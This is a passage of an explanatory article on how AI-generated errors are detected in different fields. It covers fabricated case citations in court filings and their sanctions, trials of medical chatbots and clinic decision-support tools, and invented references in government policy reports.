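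More recent evidence comes mainly from court cases, which can show that a problem persists but not how common it is. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found 117 that named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. We can't use these numbers to rank the tools by reliability without knowing how many lawyers use each one. But they do show that it still isn't safe for lawyers to skip reading the cases they cite, even when they use a specialist product.

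### Prosecutors, government lawyers and judges

Inexperience and poor resources don't explain all of the errors. Rudy Renfer had been a lawyer for 30 years, 17 of them in a United States Attorney's Office, which represents the federal government in court. In December 2025 he was defending the Department of Defense in a dispute over medical coverage. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that he had filed a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. He cited page 296 for a decision that ended on page 295 of the volume.

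The plaintiff noticed the errors and told the court. Renfer first said they were there because he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing in March 2026, he read a prepared statement that didn't mention AI, and admitted using it only when the judge went through the false passages with him. He said he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The Department of Justice reportedly fired him the next day. The court found that the legal positions in his filings were valid, even though the support he gave for them was false.

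In England, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) relied on a nonexistent case when she decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant an older case, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal points she had drawn weren't in that case either.

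*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judgment of 29 October, in which the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. Several principles she had attributed to *R v J* were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the boy's criticisms of the others.

The judgment doesn't mention AI, but the *Guardian* understands that an internet search produced an AI summary containing the invented case. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from legal research on the internet, and said it has a strict AI policy requiring accuracy checks. If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot, because search engines now show AI-written summaries to people looking for something else. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had admitted putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in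 an extradition appeal. Those errors came to light before the hearing and didn't affect the judgment.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after the parties' lawyers pointed out errors in them. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

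An invented case can also pass from a lawyer's document into a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign. Such errors are especially serious because a judge's order takes effect when issued, and other lawyers may cite it as law.

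### Whether sanctions deter

Penalties vary widely, depending partly on how lawyers respond after someone raises the problem. Vaquill AI's review of the orders covers several of these cases.

| Case | Penalty or other consequence | Lawyers' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | $5,000, shared with the firm | Stood by the cases and sent in invented excerpts |
| *People v. Crabill*, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Falsely blamed an intern |
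| *Noland*, September 2025 | $10,000 | Admitted using ChatGPT without checking |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 | Deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming about using AI |
| *Farris*, April 2026 | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case and referral for possible discipline | Admitted the errors when asked |
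| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI |

*Couvrette* involved the largest amount among American entries involving lawyers, but it is far from typical. Only 158 of the 587 entries include a meaningful sum, and the median is $3,000. The sums include both fines and orders to pay an opponent's legal fees. Vaquill AI counted 116 entries marked as involving a professional sanction.

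Ohio's Supreme Court went further on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson. She had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city and misrepresented seven real ones. When a federal court asked for copies of the invented cases, she sent 1,395 pages that didn't include them. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains that this lawsuit was one of five client matters in the complaint against her, and that a couple she had represented in a roofing dispute had won $625,000 from her for malpractice. The suspension therefore doesn't show the usual penalty for four fake citations. The federal court had already ordered her to pay $7,500 for the citations, and by March 2026 she hadn't paid any of it.

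The threat of punishment has not stopped the problem. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls hoping that publicity about *Mata* would protect other lawyers from similar mistakes, and calls that hope naive.

These figures don't prove that sanctions have no effect. Far more lawyers now use AI, and opponents know what to look for, so the count could have risen even if each AI user had become more careful. A better test would compare similar courts with different penalties and measure errors in a random sample of their filings. Charlotin's list can't be used for this because it includes only the errors that courts wrote about.

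A rough calculation with invented probabilities suggests why a typical fine might deter little. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and a court has a 30% chance of learning of it and imposing the median $3,000. The expected fine is 0.1 × 0.3 × $3,000, or $90. That may be less than the cost of half an hour of a lawyer's time, and checking every citation in a long brief takes longer than that. With a penalty the size of the one in *Couvrette*, the expected fine would be about $3,300, and checking would cost much less. The calculation leaves out publicity, lost clients and the risk of losing one's job, which probably frighten lawyers more than the fine does.

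Larger penalties would also do little about lawyers who wrongly believe they have checked their work. Renfer testified that he could have sworn he had edited the brief. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one with four in 30 days. A lawyer may file several documents before the first reprimand arrives, so such a cluster is weak evidence about deterrence.

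Courts may be more successful at discouraging cover-ups than at discouraging unchecked filings. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* for failing to verify her brief and for not being forthcoming about it. It said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The court in *Lnu* made a similar point. The prospect of leniency gives a lawyer good reason to confess quickly once caught, but less reason to read the cases before filing.

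Professional discipline also doesn't apply to self-represented litigants, the largest group in the database, because they have no licence to lose. Courts can dismiss their claims or make them pay the other side's costs, as a court in Maine did a week before the *Mata* sanction. But most people who go to court without a lawyer do so rarely, and may never hear of such a ruling.

### Why courts find errors that other fields miss

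A false citation is likely to surface in litigation because the lawyer has to put the claim in writing and cite a source for it. The opponent receives a copy and gains by discrediting it, and both sides can usually consult the same record of decided cases. In *Mata*, *Fivehouse* and Wilson's case, an opponent reported the problem.

The long list of legal errors is poor evidence that AI is worse at law than at medicine or strategy, because mistakes in those other fields are less likely to be found. A patient who receives a chatbot's diagnosis has no opponent searching it for mistakes. Neither does a minister reading a policy paper or a board reading a market forecast, unless rivals obtain a copy. These readers also have no database that shows whether a forecast is right.

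Much legal work, such as advice to clients or a lawyer's decision not to bring a claim, also happens out of an opponent's sight. The nonexistent *R v J* was in the CPS's file for more than five months before the boy's lawyers saw it, and without a legal challenge they might never have seen it. Even evidence that does reach court may be impossible to check against a database. In one of the English cases the Bureau found, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a grieving mother's victim personal statement, asking for the most tear-jerking version to secure the highest sentence.

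Opponents also miss errors. In *Noland*, the other side's lawyers apparently didn't notice the fabricated quotations until the court pointed them out, so the court refused to award those lawyers any money. In *Farris*, the judges became suspicious themselves, first because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results" and then because they couldn't find three quotations. They would have had much less reason for suspicion if the lawyer had renamed the file and removed the quotation marks.

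An invented case can help expose other errors in a brief. Once a lawyer finds that one cited case doesn't exist, people have reason to doubt the rest of the brief, and the court may discover that real cases don't support it either. This happened to Wilson, who cited four cases that didn't exist and misrepresented seven others. If invented cases disappear faster than misstated holdings, opponents will have fewer obvious reasons to look for the errors that remain.

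## Clinical errors and clinical benefits

No opponent checks a chatbot's advice to a patient, so most evidence about its clinical errors comes from tests in which doctors write the cases and decide the right answers beforehand. Researchers have also measured results at some clinics that have started using language models to check their staff's work. The results look better in the clinic studies than in the tests of advice to patients, though how much better depends on who judges the care.

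### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing whether the product would tell people to go to hospital when they needed to. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

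Researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or short written cases, in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and gender and adding or leaving out a remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to explain the situation and choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had used published guidelines to agree on the right letter, and in half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

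In the result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient's condition required. It also made the opposite mistake, sending people to a doctor in 65% of cases where they should have stayed at home. It did best between these extremes, getting 93% of cases right when the patient could wait weeks to see a doctor and 77% right when the patient needed one within two days. A model that simply told people what they hoped to hear wouldn't raise so many false alarms. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the training data, but their test can't establish this or show whether approval training contributed.

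ChatGPT Health's wrong answers often included the relevant facts. In one scenario, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version that included measurements, the patient also had low oxygen, reduced lung function and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together signal approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another scenario, it recognised early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but sometimes still advised waiting for an appointment.

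The AI's stated confidence didn't help identify these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the journal's peer review file that its confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones. The gap arose because some vignettes were easier than others. Within a vignette, confidence didn't reliably predict which answers were right.

The researchers also tested a banner meant to direct people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a senior author calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The full counts look more erratic than inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the person had identified a method and in 25 of 128 when they hadn't. In one scenario it appeared every time the message contained only symptoms and never when the same message also included laboratory values.

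### The same vignettes in other formats

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes, which covered asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the journal's reviewers objected that changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affected the answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the model 960 times. ChatGPT Health also got all 128 responses right on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). Adding these to the 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate measures how many real emergencies the product misses, because nobody chose the vignettes to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

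In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised the further objection that the Mount Sinai prompt made the model pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first, which isn't how people use a chatbot. The team gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. In some runs they kept the original wording, and in others they rewrote the case as a patient might describe it.

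| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

Free-text answers therefore under-triaged more often than letter answers did, though the errors were milder than their scores indicated. Every patient-style free-text answer that missed an emergency still advised being seen the same day, and many said to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The four-letter scale has no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the two language models that scored the answers classed this advice as C. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers rated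 20 as safe.

An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On the team's own asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in at most six of 25 when they had to choose a lettered option. Requiring a lettered answer can apparently either create an error or hide one. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

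The answer format doesn't explain all the errors in the Mount Sinai test. When the asthma vignette included measurements, ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses. The six other models also had to choose a letter, but they chose the emergency department in all 12 of their responses. ChatGPT Health may have done worse because it was using a smaller model, which the Mount Sinai log lists as a version of GPT-5-mini. The asthma vignette without measurements is more debatable. The other models also failed to choose the emergency department in eight of 12 responses, and the reviewing doctor didn't agree that the case was clearly an emergency.

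The Mount Sinai test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health underrated a worsening asthma attack in January 2026, but poor evidence about emergencies in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the measured rate depends on the format, but this doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health is safe. OpenAI responded that the test didn't reflect typical use and that the company keeps updating the model, according to the British doctors' magazine Pulse.

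The patient could not reply in either study. In the free-text answers, 60% of the advice depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% of answers included at least one question for the patient. The advice might have improved if the patient had been able to answer.

### When real people ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-run trial that tested what happens when people can reply. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom acted out one or two of ten scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

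The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
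| Mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they consulted. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was about as good at choosing care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

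The conversations lost information in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants had to pick from the list, and their final choices were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI seemed pretty confident.

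Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers paid participants £2.25 to play patients in written scenarios. A real patient can notice symptoms that a scenario leaves out, but a frightened one might also describe them worse. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the results don't measure current models. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in this trial already had plenty. In several cases where a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

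Automated conversations may not be a good substitute for trials with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and gets scripted replies from the patient, but this would leave out people who misunderstand the questions.

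### The bromide case and errors of omission

A chatbot can also cause harm by answering a question without finding out what it is for. On 5 August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report about a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he went to an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when people took bromide as a sedative. His blood tests showed signs of it, but according to Psychiatric Times (2025) his doctors didn't recognise them until they learned about the bromide.

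BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors who described the case couldn't verify what ChatGPT had told the patient, so they questioned it themselves. When they asked what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, and it didn't ask why they wanted to know, as a pharmacist probably would have. The answer may have been reasonable for uses such as cleaning, where bromide can replace chloride, but bromide can be poisonous as a replacement in the diet.

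The report describes one patient and was written without seeing his conversation with the AI. He may have ignored a warning, or phrased his question so that it seemed to be about chemistry. The report shows how such an answer could hurt someone, but not how often this happens. Under OpenAI's terms, its services aren't for diagnosing or treating illness, but that does little to protect someone who doesn't think of a salt substitute as treatment.

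Someone can check a false statement, such as a wrong dose, against a guideline. But a reader can notice an omission, such as a missing question, second diagnosis or warning about when to return, only by knowing what a complete answer would contain, which is hard for a patient. ChatGPT Health's answers about ketoacidosis had both kinds of error. They gave the right diagnosis but left out that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency, and the delay they recommended was wrong.

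Approval training may be less effective at preventing omissions than obvious false statements. A hurried rater can notice a strange claim more easily than a missing one, and may prefer an answer that looks complete to one that begins with a question. None of these studies tested this. A model could also fail to ask questions because of its pretraining, or because the developer's instructions favour quick answers.

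### Clinics where AI checked the clinician

Clinicians leave things out too, and a language model can help them notice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a GPT-4o tool called AI Consult for this. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Missing vital signs, for example, trigger a red alert, which the officer has to read before continuing but can then ignore.

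*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment and 10% fewer in ordering tests. This meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Officers with the tool made fewer omissions, such as missing history details, tests and follow-up plans, as well as fewer wrong decisions.

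OpenAI funded this study, chose the reviewing doctors and supplied several of the co-authors. Hiding the tool's use from the reviewers limits the scope for bias but doesn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the records in place of the doctors, it found a larger benefit, with 22% fewer treatment errors, which is a reason for caution about evaluations that rely only on AI judges. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better, a gap that could easily be chance.

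A more independent trial followed at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and report results for 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

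The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that patients did better, though a modest benefit is possible.

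Independent doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that they rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. However, officers could copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been rating the model's writing. The trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including correct antibiotic use and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run but not necessarily more than the full cost of the system.

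Officers at Penda often failed to use good advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe to some degree, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and rejected it in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision to follow the advice or not justified in only 28% of cases. In the 44-physician trial in Pakistan, doctors did worse when their AI advice contained planted errors, but at Penda, unused good advice was probably a larger problem than bad advice that officers followed.

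Some of the alerts mattered. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a child's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home.

### A second examination of the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that better records don't always mean better care. For each patient, a worker wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then independently examined and treated the patient. For 491 patients, this doctor later compared the worker's two plans without knowing which one had the model's help. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the research.

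The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

Laboratory tests mostly supported the doctors who had been in the room. The model's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that would also have been negative. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they would have detected. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

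A reviewer who has only the note can't see a symptom that the health worker missed or chose not to record. If the model turns a thin note into a thorough and consistent one, the reviewer will approve the change even if the worker has misunderstood the patient's illness. The same gap between approval and correctness arises in training, but here the reviewers were qualified doctors.

The Nigerian and Kenyan results conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, reviewers who read the notes preferred the AI-assisted care, but only the researchers in Nigeria also compared that care with a second examination of the same patient. Some of the error reduction at Penda could therefore have been better documentation. But the doctors in Kano weren't a perfect standard either, since a plan can differ from theirs and still be good. Penda's tool may also have worked better than the one in Nigeria.

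### What the clinics had that the chatbot users lacked

In the clinics, a trained person examined the patient and decided which facts to record. Participants in the Oxford trial had to guess which symptoms mattered, and often left out useful ones. Training a model even briefly to take a history may improve it more than adding medical knowledge, though nobody has compared the two directly. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had noted, its feedback improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

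AI Consult also checked drafts automatically. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The man who ate bromide had no such check, because ChatGPT received only what he typed and nobody with medical training reviewed his plan.

To make the advice usable, Penda's staff wrote local treatment guidelines into the model's instructions and adjusted the alerts so that officers wouldn't get too many and stop reading them. Even so, in the first month officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as would have appeared for officers without it. The rate of unresolved alerts fell after Penda began tracking them for each officer, sharing the figures and arranging coaching. The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why so much good advice went unused.

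Human review is a less dependable safeguard than these features suggest. The American radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected most of its wrong diagnoses, but the health workers in Kano could hardly tell helpful advice from unhelpful. Staff with the least training may benefit most from AI, but they are also less able to spot its mistakes.

### Why few studies follow the patients

Medicine has measurable outcomes that most strategic advice lacks. Researchers can count deaths, hospital admissions and return visits, and a laboratory test can show whether a patient has malaria. Yet in January 2026, Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tried language-model support in live clinics, and in both, researchers judged the quality of care by reviewing records.

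One obstacle is that serious outcomes are rare in primary care. The Penda trial recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. The number of patients a trial needs in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the bad outcome in the two groups. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI halved treatment failure from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a reduction of this size and aimed for 9,000 patients in total, partly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If AI reduced deaths and admissions from 0.4% to 0.3%, the formula gives about 55,000 per group. Simulations by two independent academics likewise suggested that the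 trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

Many benefits and harms also appear too late for such a trial to detect. Two weeks is long enough to find out whether a fever has gone, but not whether treating high blood pressure has prevented a stroke. Longer studies risk measuring a product that is no longer in use. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* a year later, by which time OpenAI had released newer models than GPT-4o.

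Following patients takes a lot of work, even over short periods. Penda already made routine calls eight days after a visit, but only about 39% of the patients in the 2025 study responded. In the 2026 trial, research assistants called repeatedly until they reached people, and fewer than 1% of patients were lost to follow-up.

When a consumer chatbot gives medical advice, often nobody has a record of both the advice and the outcome. The company may have the conversation without knowing what the user did next, and a hospital that diagnoses the user may never learn about the conversation. If someone with ketoacidosis waits a day because a chatbot advised it, the hospital will record the ketoacidosis and perhaps the delay, but probably not the advice.

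## Policy papers and strategic advice

Governments publish their policy papers along with the sources, so outsiders can at least check that the sources exist, whereas a chatbot's advice to a patient usually stays private. In 2025 and 2026, academics and journalists checked several government documents and found references to works that did not exist.

### Invented references in government documents

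In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises some welfare recipients. The government paid A$440,000 for the 237-page report, which appeared in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had never heard of a book that the report credited to another Sydney academic. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

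A journalist then sent a query, which is among the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. The query lists several works that don't seem to exist and a real article by Terry Carney under an invented title. Deloitte had cited Carney to support a point about software design, but in the article he argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Rudge thought an invented quotation from a federal judge was worse, because the review was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

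Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to format citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte hadn't told it AI was the cause, and demanded back the final payment of A$97,587, which Deloitte agreed to return. Deloitte then reviewed the report under its chief risk officer, corrected the references, rewrote the summary of the court case and said the findings were unaffected. In its letter, Deloitte doesn't mention any new analysis of the welfare system. That may be reasonable if the findings came from examining the software, but Deloitte doesn't explain there which findings relied on the legal sources.

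A few months earlier, a US commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which cited more than 500 sources. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of them apparently don't exist. Its reporters contacted the supposed authors, checked the journals' tables of contents and searched for the titles online. They also found real studies that the commission had misread, including one on sleep that it cited as evidence about children, although the participants were college students.

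The administration began changing the references within hours, and NOTUS counted at least 18 that it edited or replaced. Some of the new references had the same problem as the old ones. To support a claim that therapy works better than medication for children, the commission substituted a study by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who pointed out that the study covered only adults. The commission also weakened at least one claim, replacing an estimate that overprescription occurred in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases with the phrase "evidence of overprescription". Officials called the errors formatting issues and said the substance was unchanged. The White House didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, though PolitiFact considers AI the likely cause of the errors.

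South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, according to ITWeb (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of invented academic references at 10% or more. The responsible department at first maintained that the policy's substance was unaffected, African Insider (2026) reports. But on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, calling the failure "not a mere technical issue" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He thought AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

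The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). The new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). South Africa chose to rework the policy itself, while Deloitte and the American commission mostly corrected their references.

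When a conclusion stays the same after its sources turn out to be fake, the writers may have had other good evidence for it, or they may have reached the conclusion first and added the sources later. Rudge suspected something like the second explanation and called the academic citations in Deloitte's report "tokens of legitimacy". People added sources this way long before chatbots, but a chatbot makes it much quicker because it can produce a plausible reference for any sentence. Pretrained models also invent details like these titles, so approval training isn't needed to explain them.

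### Why policy is harder to check than a court filing

Unlike a legal brief, a policy paper has no opponent who must answer it. These cases came to light because Rudge happened to know the field and the American reporters chanced to look. The number of documents exposed so far is therefore a poor guide to how many contain invented sources.

A policy gets the same scrutiny as a legal brief if someone sues over it. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. Their side looked for the seven articles the department had cited and couldn't find five of them as cited. Of those five, two appeared to be made up and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals.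 In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Columbia called references like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the policy while the case continues.

The citations were a small part of that decision. The judge also found that the policy was probably too vague, went against the evidence and departed from earlier policy without explanation. The ruling is preliminary, and the department had barely defended the policy on its merits. Still, the opponents' check took weeks rather than years. Nobody would have had the same reason to do it if the policy had not cost them money.

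Even a policy paper with perfect references can recommend something that doesn't work, and it may take years to find out. What a government observes afterwards is a sum:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of the policy} + \text{effect of everything else}$$

Suppose an AI recommends a job-training scheme that raises employment by one percentage point, while a recession lowers it by three. The minister sees a fall of two points and concludes that the advice was bad. In a boom that added three points, the same advice would seem to have raised employment by four.

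In the grant case, the judge noted that teenage births in the United States had fallen by about two-thirds over two decades and took this as a sign that the grant programme was succeeding. But Congress created the programme only in 2010, partway through that period, and a national trend can't show how much of the later fall was due to the grants. Researchers can better estimate a programme's effect by comparing similar places or people with and without it. Congress reserved most of the grant money for approaches that had passed a rigorous evaluation. Researchers can't make such a comparison when a policy takes effect across the whole country on the same day.

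Consultants also publish claims for business readers, and sometimes someone happens to be able to check them. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). These organisations could check the claims because they knew what they had done, but no one has that kind of knowledge about whether a company ought to enter a new market.

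### Fashionable strategy for every company

Nobody can look up the right strategy, so one way to test a strategic adviser is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested seven models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They gave the models seven common business dilemmas, each with two opposed options, and varied the company and its circumstances across about 15,000 simulations.

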